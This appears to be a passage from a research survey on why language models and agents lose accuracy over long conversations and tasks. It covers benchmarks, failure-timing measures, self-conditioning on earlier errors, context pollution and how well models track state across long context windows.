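In an earlier round with four models, Chen and colleagues took conversations that a model consistently failed and put all the user's information and the final question into one message. As a control, they did the same with conversations that the model consistently passed.

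| Type of scenario | Average pass rate of the nine models (%) | Failed conversations that passed as one message (%) | Passed conversations that still passed as one message (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changing requirements | 92.0 | 81.2 | 91.0 |
| Requirements that have to hold together | 57.4 | 78.1 | 92.0 |
| A strict rule against a preference | 57.2 | 54.7 | 73.0 |
| A project that grows too large | 24.6 | 34.4 | 55.0 |
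| A plan that no longer makes sense | 25.0 | 1.6 | 13.6 |

In the first two rows, about four out of five failures disappeared when the models got the same facts in a single message, and the control cases barely changed, so the conversation was the main problem. In the last row, only 1 of 64 failures disappeared. Chen and colleagues take this as a sign that models find it difficult to abandon an outdated plan in any format. But only 3 of the 22 conversations that had passed still passed as a single message. The single message was harder for the models in those cases, so the comparison can't isolate the conversation's effect.

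The passing standard also depends partly on judgement, since some users who ask for a rollout plan want only the plan. Human reviewers accepted 87 of 100 scenarios as plausible, logically sound and fairly marked.

### Repeated success and time to first failure

A company that uses an agent for customer service may care less about its average than about whether it succeeds every time. The measure pass^k is the probability that an agent succeeds on all of k separate attempts at the same task. It comes from τ-bench, a 2024 benchmark in which an agent helps simulated customers of a shop or an airline. If an agent succeeds in c of n recorded attempts, the estimate for that task is

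pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts out of n. This is the share of all possible groups of k attempts that contain no failure. The final figure is the average over all tasks.

The two models in the sharding example both averaged 60 per cent. The one that always solved the same six instructions has a pass^k of 60 per cent for any k. The one with mixed results has a pass^2 of 38 per cent, a pass^4 of 12 per cent and a pass^8 of zero. So pass^k measures unreliability that can't be seen in the average, but it doesn't show when in a session the failures occurred. τ²-bench, a successor to the benchmark, is still in use. In *TRACE*, Chowdhury, Acikgoz and colleagues took about 10,000 runs from four benchmarks, including τ²-bench, by models such as GPT-5.4 Mini and Kimi K2.5, to classify the abilities that failing agents lacked.

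Bogdanov, Manakina and Lung (2026), in *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents*, measured timing with survival analysis, which medical researchers use to study how long patients live after treatment. It treats the first failure as an event that happens at some step T. The hazard at step t is the probability of failing there after getting that far without a failure, and survival is the probability of having no failure up to and including t:

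h(t) = P(T = t | T ≥ t)

S(t) = (1 − h(1)) × (1 − h(2)) × … × (1 − h(t))

If 6 of 100 runs fail at the first step, the hazard at that step is 6 per cent. If 2 of the remaining 94 fail at the second step, the hazard there is about 2 per cent, and survival after both steps is 92 per cent. Runs that finish without failing are also included, as evidence that any failure would have come after they ended.

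Measuring an agent's completion rate separately from its hazard rate, the chance of failing at each step, helps avoid the common mistake of treating a low completion rate as evidence that the agent gets worse over time. An agent with a constant 1 per cent hazard rate has only a 37 per cent chance of completing 100 steps, although it is no more likely to fail at the last step than at the first. Later steps are riskier only if the hazard rate rises.

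Bogdanov and colleagues applied the method to 84,540 runs of a game based on the marshmallow test, a psychology experiment on delayed rewards. At each of 20 steps, a model could take a small reward and end the run, or wait for one twice as large at the end. About one run in six ended early, and 6 per cent of all runs ended at the first step. The eight models were mostly small or old, and some had instructions to play a child who craves marshmallows, so taking the reward was not clearly an error. The game also had no accumulating work through which a mistake could affect later steps. These failure rates therefore don't apply to agents in general, although the method does.

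### Artificial tasks, simulated users and harder questions

Real users rarely reveal exactly one fact per turn. Laban and Hayashi accept this, but argue that their experiment probably underestimates the loss, because the simulated user never gets confused and always supplies everything the assistant needs. Their result with two shards also shows that the loss doesn't depend on splitting the information into many shards. However, a real user might help by pointing out a wrong answer, which the simulated user doesn't do.

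Performance does not fall in every multi-turn conversation. When Laban and Hayashi had GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini translate a ten-sentence document two sentences at a time, scores did not fall. Each new pair of sentences added to the translation without changing the earlier part, whereas in the tasks where scores fell, new information could change the whole answer.

A simulated user can also spoil a test by revealing a fact too early or leaving it out. In Laban and Hayashi's manual check, about 98 per cent of the inspected conversations were valid despite occasional slips. Their simulated user only had to choose and rephrase the next shard, which is easier than acting out a whole scenario. When Chen and colleagues gave a model all the details of a scenario and let it play the user freely, only 3 of 40 conversations followed the scenario. When fixed rules decided what the user should do next,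 and a model only interpreted the replies and wrote the messages, 35 of 40 did. Human reviewers rated these conversations 4.4 out of 5 for naturalness, but that doesn't show that real users would behave the same way.

Using a fixed transcript avoids these mistakes, but the score then depends partly on which model produced the transcript. Chen and colleagues took scenarios in which one model passed and another failed, and gave the failing model the user messages from the passing model's conversation. The failing model then passed 46 per cent of the time. When the passing model was given the user messages from the failed conversation, it failed 54 per cent of the time. When a model was given the messages from its own earlier run, its result changed in under 4 per cent of cases.

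The most serious objection to results such as the 47-point drop in LongDS-Bench is that later questions may be harder. Munnangi and Savage (2026) investigated this in *ThReadMed-QA*, using patients' questions from a Reddit forum where verified health professionals reply. They gave five models 238 conversations, and GPT-4o scored each reply against the physician's answer. GPT-5 averaged 75.2 out of 100 on the first question and 59.0 on the third, while Claude Haiku 4.5 fell from 72.3 to 47.3. Replies were wrong 35 to 44 per cent of the time after a wrong reply, compared with 6 to 22 per cent after a correct one.

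A model may give several wrong answers in a row because one error causes the next or because the medical case is difficult. To separate these explanations, Munnangi and Savage replaced all of each model's earlier replies with the physicians' answers. GPT-5's score on the third question fell further, to 50.0, and GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B also did worse. Claude Haiku 4.5 improved by only 3.6 points. The researchers concluded that harder follow-up questions explain most of the decline.

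That conclusion is plausible, but replacing the models' answers with physicians' answers changed the length of the history as well as its accuracy. The physicians' answers averaged 62 words and the models' between 227 and 386, so the models may have lost useful detail or copied the shorter style. Munnangi and Savage also did not check GPT-4o's scores against ratings by physicians. Still, their experiment is a strong reason not to attribute every late decline to earlier errors. The recap and single-message comparisons are better evidence that conversation itself lowers performance, because they keep the final question and the facts the same.

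### What a test needs to catch a delayed failure

A test can reveal a delayed failure only if a later answer depends on the early error, and the budget example showed that a long session doesn't guarantee this. Researchers can find the error either way by checking the assistant's running total after each turn as well as its decision. They would then see the error at turn 3 and the failure at turn 40, whereas a survival curve for wrong decisions would record only turn 40.

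The checks also have to continue after the assistant succeeds, as they did in the programming study, because a correct result can break later. The user's messages have to respond to what the assistant actually wrote, or the user may object to a refusal that the assistant never made.

Researchers need further runs to find out whether the early error caused the failure. If the assistant handles the 700 invoice correctly when all the invoices arrive in one message, the question is not too hard for it. If it also does so after 39 turns in which only the misread figure and the resulting totals have been corrected, the length of the session did not cause the failure either. Changing only those figures would avoid the differences in length and style that complicate the medical experiment. Researchers would need to run each version and the original history several times, because a single success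 might be luck.

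## Why does an early mistake lead to later ones?

The budget assistant misread one invoice in 40 turns and made no other mistake. Its totals stayed wrong because it calculated each one from the last. An early mistake might also increase the chance that the model makes new ones. Testing for that requires a baseline for how often long tasks would fail if every mistake were independent of the others.

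### Independent errors

Suppose that an agent gets each step right with probability p, whatever came before, and that a single error ruins the task. Its chance of completing t steps is pᵗ, which is where the earlier figure of 37 per cent for 100 steps at a 1 per cent error rate comes from. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, rearrange the formula to give the length H at which the chance of success drops to s:

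H = ln(s) / ln(p)

For an even chance (s = 0.5), H is about 69 steps at 99 per cent accuracy and about 693 steps at 99.9 per cent.

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a model in which an agent's risk of failure stays constant over the length of a task, measured by the time a person would need to do it. The length at which the agent succeeds half the time is then its half-life, like that of a radioactive substance. Under this model, the agent should succeed 80 per cent of the time on tasks about a third as long.

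If the error rate is 1 per cent until the first error and 5 per cent afterwards, the chance of completing 100 steps without an error is still 37 per cent, because the higher rate applies only after an error has happened. But the average number of errors rises from 1 to about 2.5. This increase matters a great deal in a task that can still succeed after one error but not after three, and it can't be detected by counting only the runs without errors.

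Comparisons of short and long tasks are weak evidence that early mistakes lead to later ones, because longer tasks may simply contain harder steps. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) compared ten models on tasks of four lengths and reports that average success fell from 76.3 per cent on short tasks to 59.8 per cent on medium ones. For most of the models, the drop was bigger than a constant error rate predicts, which could mean that agents persist in their early errors. But the decline did not continue through the longest tasks, as success was 50.5 per cent on long tasks and 52.1 per cent on very long ones.

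Researchers disagree about whether the risk of failure rises or falls during a task. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) reports that accuracy per step fell from 58 per cent in the first third of long runs to 44 per cent in the last third, but Ord concluded in 2026 that the risk probably declines as a task goes on. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, explains how the average risk can fall even when the risk within each task stays constant. Suppose half of all tasks have a 5 per cent risk of failure at every step and the other half have a 0.1 per cent risk. The average risk at the first step is about 2.6 per cent. After 100 steps, nearly all the risky tasks have failed, and the average risk among the remaining tasks is about 0.13 per cent. Zhao also proves that success curves of the usual mathematical forms can't rule out a rising risk within each task, however precisely researchers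 measure them.

Zhao also gave two open reasoning models the same opening steps in a shorter task and in one twice as long. In all four experiments, accuracy on the shared steps was lower in the longer version, mostly because of the longer lists in the prompt. So a model can be less reliable on a long task from the first steps, before much history has built up.

### Errors planted in the history

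To learn how errors in the history affect later answers, researchers have to insert them and keep everything else the same. Sinha and colleagues did this with a task that needs no planning or outside knowledge. The prompt lists common five-letter words, each with a number between −99 and 99. At every turn the user names one or more words, and the model adds their numbers to a running total. If the first two words are "alarm" (88) and "coach" (−31), the first answer is 57. If the next two are "doubt" (−64) and "cable" (−32), the second answer is −39.

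In this experiment, a turn counts as correct if the model updates its previous total correctly, even if that total was already wrong. The budget assistant would lose a mark only at turn 3. A drop in accuracy on this measure therefore means that the model is making new mistakes.

Sinha and colleagues tested Qwen3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters and Gemma 3 models with 4 to 27 billion, without letting them reason before they answered. With one word per turn, all but the two smallest were almost perfect on the first turn. But even the best, Qwen3 32B, was more likely than not to make an error within 15 turns, and accuracy on individual turns fell as the conversation went on.

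To separate the effect of length from the effect of earlier errors, Sinha and colleagues replaced the models' earlier answers with artificial ones, varied the share that was wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. Even with an entirely correct history, accuracy was lower than at the start, so length alone reduces accuracy somewhat. Accuracy fell further as the share of wrong answers rose. They call this second effect self-conditioning, meaning that a model makes more errors when its history contains its own earlier errors.

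Larger models stayed accurate over more turns, but they were no less prone to self-conditioning. Three much larger models, Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3 235B, were nearly perfect at turn 100 when all the earlier answers were correct, yet they still got worse as the share of errors increased. Sinha and colleagues suggest that this happens because training teaches a model to continue a text in the most likely way, and after many wrong answers, another wrong answer is likely. That would explain why larger models, which are better at picking up patterns, are no less affected, but the experiment does not test this explanation.

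Wang, An and colleagues (2026), in *The Cost of Failure*, ran a similar test on tasks closer to an agent's usual work than a running sum. They used ALFWorld, a simulated home in which an agent finds and moves objects by typing commands. In ordinary runs, Qwen3 8B completed 40.1 per cent of tasks when its history contained no failed commands, and 6.7 per cent when failed commands made up at least 40 per cent of that history. Hard tasks produce both more failed commands and fewer successes, so this gap doesn't show what effect the failed commands themselves have.

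In the controlled version, the researchers stopped runs partway and inserted up to three turns in which the agent tried an invalid command and got an error message. The commands changed nothing in the simulated home, and the agent had as many actions left as before. In a comparison version, they inserted neutral turns of the same length. The table gives the change in success rate, in percentage points, for insertions a quarter of the way through a run and then halfway through.

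| Turns inserted | Failed commands | Neutral turns | Extra loss from the failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −4.7, −4.3 | −0.9, −2.3 | 3.8, 2.0 |
| 2 | −5.7, −6.0 | −3.8, −3.0 | 1.9, 3.0 |
| 3 | −8.2, −8.8 | −5.6, −5.9 | 2.6, 2.9 |

So the failures did only 2 to 4 points of harm beyond the effect of the space they took up. A history that is 40 per cent failures contains far more than three of them, so these losses aren't directly comparable with the 33-point gap in ordinary runs. Still, it would be a mistake to attribute the whole gap to earlier errors. The inserted failures also came with error messages, whereas nothing in the budget assistant's history marks 5,400 as wrong.

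### A wrong value and correct steps

Self-conditioning can't explain the budget session, because every step after turn 3 was correct. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (Serval, 2026) separates the two kinds of damage by scoring several parts of each answer independently. The model receives up to 400 records, one per message. For each record, it must copy a code in capitals and add two numbers, which Serval calls local processing. It must also state how many records it has seen so far and flag any code that has appeared before.

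Qwen3 8B, again without reasoning, went through the task 20 times and never got the count wrong in 8,000 steps. Serval then changed one of the model's own lines, at around step 100, to make the count 10 too high. In all 20 runs the model kept adding one to the wrong count, and no run had returned to the true count 16 to 20 steps later. The model could have recounted, because all the records were still in its history. When Serval put the correct count before every new message, all 20 runs recovered within two steps.

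The same model got the count wrong in all 20 runs when Serval inserted a block of irrelevant text before each record, while any effect on local processing was too small to detect. A test that gave each answer a single mark would have missed this, since most of every answer was still right. Sinha and colleagues saw errors in a running sum without any irrelevant text, but their task requires a lookup and a two-digit addition at each turn, whereas Serval's count only goes up by one.

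Some late errors may not result from earlier ones. The model became worse at spotting repeated codes after step 200, partly because it began to report new codes as repeats. Serval then examined only the steps with no earlier error of any kind in the history, and the rise in errors remained. This result is based on ten late errors across two machines, so it is suggestive at best.

### The effect of reasoning

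Many current models write out reasoning before they answer. When Sinha and colleagues turned this reasoning on in the Qwen3 models, self-conditioning disappeared. Accuracy at turn 100 stayed the same even when every answer in the history was wrong.

Two things may explain why these models are less affected by errors in their history. They are trained partly by trial and error, with rewards for correct results, which may weaken the tendency to continue whatever pattern the history contains. In this experiment, the history also leaves out their reasoning from earlier turns, so each turn depends less on the ones before it. The second explanation fits the models' written reasoning, which did not refer back to their previous answers. Gemma 3 models told to think step by step still made more errors when their history contained errors, so that instruction alone wasn't enough.

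Even a model that ignores its previous answers can build on an error it made earlier in the same reasoning. *FoE* (2026) traces errors within single stretches of reasoning and describes how later lines reuse a wrong value or assumption, sometimes through a "correction" that changes the wording but keeps the mistake.

A larger difficulty is applying the result to agents. A model adding up numbers can ignore its past answers because the user's messages contain everything it needs, but an agent halfway through editing a program has to build on its earlier work. Sinha and colleagues examined published notes on failed agent runs and judged that about 20 per cent of the failures in one benchmark, 33 per cent in another and 48 per cent in ALFWorld resembled self-conditioning. These are loose estimates based on other people's descriptions, and an agent may repeat a mistake because it has no other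 approach, rather than because of self-conditioning.

### Conversations without the model's replies

In real conversations, the model's earlier replies contain useful work as well as errors. In *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026) removed those replies to measure whether they help or hurt overall. Four models, from Qwen3 4B to GPT-5.2, answered each message in logged conversations between people and chatbots, with the full history and with several reduced versions of it. GPT-5 then judged which answer was better.

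Replacing the earlier replies with one-sentence summaries often produced better answers than keeping them in full, and keeping only the latest exchange often worked as well as keeping everything. Removing all the replies but keeping the user's messages made answers somewhat worse, and removing the user's messages too made them much worse. Cutting the history often did little harm partly because people change the subject, and 36.4 per cent of later messages could be answered without any history.

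In one conversation, the user asked for code based on UMAP, a method for drawing complicated data as a flat map, and three turns later asked for code based on another method, t-SNE, instead. The model copied a setting (the Jaccard metric) from its UMAP code into the t-SNE code, which caused a bug. When the history didn't include the UMAP reply, the model wrote correct code.

Huang and colleagues call this context pollution. They used Claude Haiku 4.5 to label GPT-5.2's answers, and it flagged context pollution in 104 of 729 turns (14.3 per cent) and in 39 per cent of conversations. The most common form was an answer that kept following an earlier interpretation after the user had changed the request. The next most common were carried-over code and then invented facts that the model repeated as true.

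The researchers checked whether length was responsible by replacing the earlier replies with unrelated text of the same length, and every flagged case in the three main categories disappeared. The labels had to change, because an answer can hardly carry over a bug from code that is no longer there, so this result is less informative than it looks. The comparison of whole answers is better evidence. In that comparison, the earlier replies as a group slightly improved the answers, at least when the judge saw the full conversation. In most of these tests, the earlier replies also came from the original logs and not from the model being tested.

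In *What If LLMs Ate Their Words*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) used the split-up instructions from Laban and Hayashi's experiment, which have correct answers to score against. Five models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Grok 4.5, first worked through the conversations normally. On a scale from 0 to 1, they scored between 0.137 and 0.224 lower than when they received the full instruction at once. Li and colleagues then replayed 2,973 of the conversations with the same user messages, but replaced every model reply before the last with "Acknowledged". The model wrote a new final answer from this altered history.

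The average score rose from 0.550 to 0.577, a small gain compared with the losses from splitting up the instruction. The effect varied widely by task and model. Scores rose by 0.223 on tasks where the model had to call software functions, but fell by 0.133 on programming tasks, perhaps because a draft program is worth keeping even if it needs changes. DeepSeek V3.2's average score fell by 0.149, while the other four models improved.

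Among tasks with a clear right or wrong answer, removing the replies turned 303 of 595 failures into successes and 195 of 1,329 successes into failures. Failed conversations were much more likely to change, though some outcomes would change on any second attempt. To check for that, Li and colleagues had Qwen3 14B write the final answer again in 40 of its weaker conversations, with nothing changed. Removing the replies scored 0.358 higher than this unedited replay, so a second attempt alone doesn't explain the gain in those cases.

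They also tested whether shorter histories were responsible. In 264 conversations, they repeated "Acknowledged" until each replacement had as many words as the original reply. Scores rose by 0.068, compared with 0.069 when the word appeared only once. The content of the replies evidently mattered more than their length, although a word repeated hundreds of times is unusual in a conversation and may have effects of its own.

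### Changing one reply at a time

Emptying the whole history doesn't reveal which reply did the harm, so Li and colleagues used a procedure they call Turn Surgery. They take a finished conversation and replace one of the model's replies with "Acknowledged", leaving everything before it unchanged. They then replay the user's remaining recorded messages in order, and the model writes new replies to them. If the conversation had six replies before the last, this produces six edited versions, each with a different reply replaced.

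They applied it to 237 conversations in which a model had done clearly worse than with the full instruction, and obtained 1,440 edited versions. The average score rose by 0.148. At least one edit helped in 151 of the conversations (63.7 per cent), and more than one helped in 100 of those, so the failure often did not depend on a single reply. Averaged over conversations, 31.5 per cent of edits helped, 57.6 per cent made no difference and 10.8 per cent made things worse.

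How recent a reply was made almost no difference to how much it mattered. The correlation between an edit's effect and its distance from the final message was −0.005, effectively zero, and replies earlier in the conversation mattered only slightly more than later ones. A developer who kept only the last few turns would therefore have no reason to expect this to remove the harmful replies or keep the useful ones.

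The figure of 63.7 per cent is not the share of failures that an earlier reply caused, because it may include improvements that happened by chance. Each conversation got about six edited versions, and each version was also a new attempt. If a failed conversation had a 10 per cent chance of coming out better on any new attempt, 47 per cent of conversations would improve at least once in six attempts even if the edits had no effect. The models ran at the setting that minimises randomness, but their output still varied. When Li and colleagues ran the strongest edit from each of 60 conversations three times in all, only 43 gave the same kind of result every time.

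Here too, the fair comparison is with an unedited replay. For each of 219 edits to Qwen3 14B's conversations, Li and colleagues ran a second version that kept the original reply and regenerated everything after it. The edited versions scored 0.085 higher on average, with 57 better, 127 the same and 35 worse. Individual replies therefore affect the outcome, but the effect is smaller than in the headline figures. A helpful edit also doesn't prove that the original reply contained an error. The reply may have answered an incomplete question correctly, and the model then failed to revise that answer.

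All this keeps the user's messages fixed, but a real user who got "Acknowledged" in reply to a question would probably have written something different next. Munnangi and Savage replaced models' replies with physicians' answers and saw GPT-5 do worse afterwards, so better earlier replies do not guarantee a better later answer.

### The apparent author of a mistake

Models often miss their own earlier mistakes when they reread the history, even though they can often catch the same mistakes in someone else's text. *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (2026) summarises 2025 results from Tsui, who measured this blind spot at 64.5 per cent on average across 14 open models.

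In *The Self-Correction Illusion*, Chen, Su and colleagues (2026) tested whether the label on a false claim affects whether a model corrects it. Software that runs a language model labels each part of the history with a role, such as user, assistant or tool. The researchers inserted a false claim into a model's own reasoning, for example that 5 × 16 is 96, and kept the cases in which the model carried on without correcting it. They then asked the model to check its work. In some versions of the test, they also repeated the claim, character for character, as a user's message, a calculator's output or an entry in the system's memory.

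Qwen2.5 72B explicitly rejected the false claim in 16.7 per cent of arithmetic problems when the claim appeared only in the model's own reasoning, and in 70 per cent when it also appeared as a memory entry. For Llama 3.3 70B, the figures were 0 and 86.7 per cent. A second copy in the model's own reasoning raised Qwen's rate by only 6.7 points, so the repetition itself was not the reason for the improvement. In ten of twelve combinations of model and task, at least one change of label brought a statistically reliable improvement, by between 23 and 93 percentage points.

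The model named the error more often, but its final answers hardly changed, because it had often reached the right result without mentioning the false step. The effect was also weaker in models that already caught most errors, and DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, caught every error under every label. Each combination had only 30 problems, and most of the models are old.

A companion test measured final answers on arithmetic problems that Qwen2.5 72B could solve. The model adopted a false claim about 83 per cent of the time when it appeared in the model's own reasoning, and at most 3.3 per cent of the time when the same claim came from a user, tool or memory entry. But with a one-sentence instruction to treat the memory as true without checking, it accepted the false claim 70 per cent of the time. The budget assistant is in a similar situation, because its task seems to require continuing from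 the recorded total.

More recent models show a related pattern in tasks where their actions have lasting effects. In *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*, Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026) used a task in which an agent fills in a grid, such as a weekly plan, after looking up what belongs in each square. They stopped runs at 319 points after an agent had entered a wrong value, then had GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 take over from versions that had the same grid but different histories. The score was the share of the next few unfinished or wrong squares that ended up right.

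| What the history contained | Squares right (%) |
|---|---|
| The original error | 50.1 |
| The error, plus a note with no useful information | 50.6 |
| The error, plus a note naming it and giving the right value | 65.8 |
| The agent's action rewritten as if it had entered the right value | 43.7 |

The right value was visible in both of the last two versions, but it helped in one and did harm in the other, because the history now agreed with itself and no longer matched the grid. A model that relied on the history would have had no reason to recheck that square. This doesn't explain most of the loss, which fell on other squares. The two versions also differ in both truth and apparent author, so the experiment can't show how much each contributed.

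A second test by Pakhomov and colleagues isolates the mismatch better. After an agent wrote to a database, they controlled both whether the change was actually there and whether the agent saw a success or failure message. When the change was missing, agents completed 45 per cent of tasks after a failure message and 28 per cent after a false success message. When the change was there, they completed 38 per cent after a false failure message and 49 per cent after a success message. Later steps went wrong when the agent's working state no longer matched the environment state, as with the agent that waited 81 turns for a reply to a message its colleague never received.

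### Recovery after a mistake

An early mistake does not always make a run fail. *When to Intervene?* (2026) tracked errors through agents' runs and found that agents often corrected them without help. They recovered from an average of 71.9 per cent of their errors in successful runs and 37.8 per cent in unsuccessful ones. This difference is partly to be expected, because uncorrected errors are one of the main reasons runs fail.

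In the same study, when the agent had recovered from one error, it recovered from 76 per cent of later errors of the same type but only 47.5 per cent of later errors of a different type. A record of a mistake and its correction may therefore help an agent, whereas a record of mistakes alone made things worse in the experiments with planted errors. However, the same pattern would also appear if some types of error were easier to fix than others, because an agent that can fix one error of an easy type can usually fix the next.

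*How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, however, reports that agents rarely recovered after an error. *Capable but Unreliable* (2026) reports that each step off the standard route to a solution made the next step 22.7 percentage points more likely to be off it too. Leaving the standard route isn't always an error, and even an agent that has noticed the problem may need several steps to return. The budget assistant could have returned in one step by adding up the invoices again, but nothing before turn 40 gave it a reason to.

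## Does a longer context window solve the problem or hide it?

The budget assistant would have to add up the invoices again to correct its total at turn 40, and it can do that only if they are still in its history. A longer context window keeps them there. If Summer Yue is right that compaction removed her agent's instruction to wait, a large enough window would have prevented that loss too.

But a model may not use everything in its window. The handbook *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) gives an example in which guidance from the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) was still in the window twenty turns later but did not appear in the model's written reasoning. The model may have followed the guidance anyway, so its absence from the reasoning only hints at a problem.

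To work from a long history, a model has to hold the text, find a fact in it, and identify which of several successive values is current. In the budget session, all 40 turns have to fit in the window, and the model has to find the figure 4,500 in the user's message at turn 3. It also has to identify that only the last of its six running totals, from 1,800 to 19,800, is current. If it used the total from turn 25 (16,300), it would correctly approve the 700 invoice, but on the basis of an outdated total.

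*The State of Context Engineering* (Breunig, 2026) describes how context windows grew from about 128,000 tokens to 1 million with Gemini 1.5 in 2024, when many developers hoped to put everything in the window and let the model sort it out. GPT-6 Astra also accepts 1 million tokens, which Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra (max)* estimates to be about 1,500 pages. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* lists the same size for Anthropic's model.

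### Finding a fact

In 2023, researchers found that language models used information at the beginning and end of a long text better than information in the middle. *General Decision Models* (2026) reports the same pattern in three newer models, including DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GLM-5.3, on texts of only 4,000 to 16,000 tokens. A message's position in a conversation changes as the session grows. Turn 25 is at the end of the history when the assistant answers it, but near the middle by turn 50.

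However, models have become much better at simple searches. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* cites a 2024 test of 17 models that all advertised windows of at least 32,000 tokens, but only about half still performed satisfactorily at that length. Yen, Mani and colleagues (2026) used some of that test's retrieval tasks in *LEAPS*, and leading models such as GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 were nearly perfect at 512,000 tokens.

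Searches that take several steps are still harder. In the GraphWalks test, the model reads a long list of links between points and must find, for example, every point a certain number of links away from a given one. Agentpedia, citing Anthropic's June 2026 system card, gives Claude Mythos 5 a score of 91.1 out of 100 on this task at 256,000 tokens and 79.4 at 1 million. When the model only had to find the points that link directly to a given one, it scored 97.5 at 1 million.

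The difficulty of the question can matter as much as the length of the text. *Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PredicateLongBench* (2026) tested models including GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 on texts of 128,000 tokens or more. Several did well on the basic versions of the tasks, but scores fell sharply on harder versions.

Accuracy also depends on what the surrounding text contains. In *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?* (2026), Gemini 3 Flash had to pick out the document that answered a search query. Its first choice was right 95 per cent of the time with 500 documents in the window and 16.2 per cent with 10,000. The larger collection had both more text and more documents that could be mistaken for the right one, so the experiment can't separate the two effects.

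*Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (2026) comes closer to testing length alone. Its experiment put up to 63,000 tokens of ordinary, digit-free prose in front of arithmetic problems, and gpt-oss-20b's error rate stayed within four percentage points. The experiment covered only one small model and one kind of task, and each problem was self-contained. In Serval's experiment, by contrast, Qwen3 8B had to carry a number across interruptions, and the irrelevant text made it lose count in every run.

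### Knowing which value is current

An outdated value is a particularly difficult distraction because it was once correct. In *Unable to Forget*, Wang and Sun (2025) gave models a stream of updates and asked only for the latest values. These came just before the question and should have been easy to find, but accuracy fell towards zero as older values accumulated. The models gave outdated values instead, and telling them to ignore the earlier input helped little.

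Chattaraj and Raj (2026), in *LLMs Remember First, Forget Last*, compared how well 39 models remember old and new values. Each model read a stream of values for 46 categories, with between 3 and 300 values per category. For example, the value for visual art might be impressionism at first and baroque later. The model then had to give either the first or the latest value in each category. The text was the same for both questions, so its length can't explain a difference between them.

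With 3 values per category, the models were about 94 per cent accurate on both the first and latest values. With 300, they got 25 per cent of the first values right and only 3 per cent of the latest ones. When they got a latest value wrong, they gave an older value from the same category 56 per cent of the time and almost never invented one. The size of a model's context window did not predict how well it recalled first values.

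Few sessions contain close to 300 versions of 46 facts, and not all models had this weakness. Out of a maximum combined score of about 188, OpenAI's o1 got 186 for first values and 22 for latest values, while Claude 4.5 Opus got 178 and 170. The comparison includes no models newer than the GPT-5 generation, so it can't show how common the problem is now.

In both experiments, the current value is written somewhere in the text. In the budget session, the true total never appears after turn 3, so the model would have to work it out from the invoices. Yen and colleagues call this state tracking. Their six tests include following balls as someone swaps the cups that cover them, counting piles of coins, and working out what a program's code looks like after a long series of edits. Each change is simple, but missing one can make the final answer wrong.

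The table gives the average results for five leading models at three lengths. The scores are standardised, so 0 is the average across all 30 models and all lengths tested, and 1 is one standard deviation above it. The naive strategy is a simple rule such as guessing.

| Model | 8,000 tokens | 32,000 tokens | 128,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2.07 | 1.45 | 1.28 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 1.97 | 1.32 | 1.09 |
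| Claude Sonnet 5 | 1.92 | 1.60 | 1.00 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2.04 | 1.70 | 0.82 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 2.04 | 1.18 | 0.52 |
| Naive strategy | −0.16 | −0.32 | −0.40 |

At 512,000 tokens, these models could find a stated fact almost perfectly, but they often did no better than the naive strategy at tracking cups, coins or orders in a simulated market. The models read each record all at once and had given no earlier answers, so self-conditioning can't explain the decline.

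Yen and colleagues told the models not to use code, because many real tasks can't be reduced to a program. An agent that kept its budget in a spreadsheet would avoid most of this difficulty, though the spreadsheet wouldn't catch a wrong entry, such as 5,400 instead of 4,500. The budget is also easier than some of the tests, since it resembles adding and removing coins, which the models handled much better than swapping piles at shorter lengths. The results don't cover the stronger models that Anthropic and OpenAI have released since.

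### Longer recall and less cooperation

A longer history can also change an agent's behaviour even when nobody has asked it to find or calculate anything. In *The Memory Curse*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) had two or three copies of the same model play games in which each player can gain by acting selfishly, but everyone does better if they all cooperate. One was the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players choose at the same time to cooperate or defect.

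The experiment used seven open-weight models and four games, with 500 rounds per match. Liu and colleagues told the players that another round was very likely, and instructed them to aim for the highest long-term reward and write out their reasoning before each choice. They varied how many past rounds the players could see, from none to 80, and ran each combination three times.

Cooperation declined with longer histories in 18 of the 28 pairings of model and game. In the other 10, it stayed at 95 per cent or higher once the players could see some history. The table shows the percentage of cooperative choices in four pairings.

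| Model and game | No past rounds visible | 2 rounds | 10 rounds | 80 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, prisoner's dilemma | 47.4 | 92.1 | 23.4 | 20.6 |
| Gemma 3 12B, trust game | 1.4 | 51.2 | 31.8 | 9.5 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, public goods game | 0.0 | 75.4 | 23.1 | 4.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, public goods game | 2.9 | 99.8 | 100.0 | 100.0 |

Some memory was useful, since players with none rarely cooperated in most of the games. Liu and colleagues suggest that a longer memory did harm because it kept old conflicts in view. If one player defects and the other retaliates, both moves drop out of a two-round history after two more rounds but stay in an 80-round history for 80 rounds.

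To test whether the content or the length was responsible, the researchers kept 80 rounds of the trust game visible but replaced the oldest 78 with invented records of mutual cooperation. Cooperation recovered substantially in all five models tested, and recovered less when more of the real rounds were kept. This is good evidence that content matters, but the invented history was false, and a player that stops trusting a partner after repeated defections may be responding sensibly to an accurate record.

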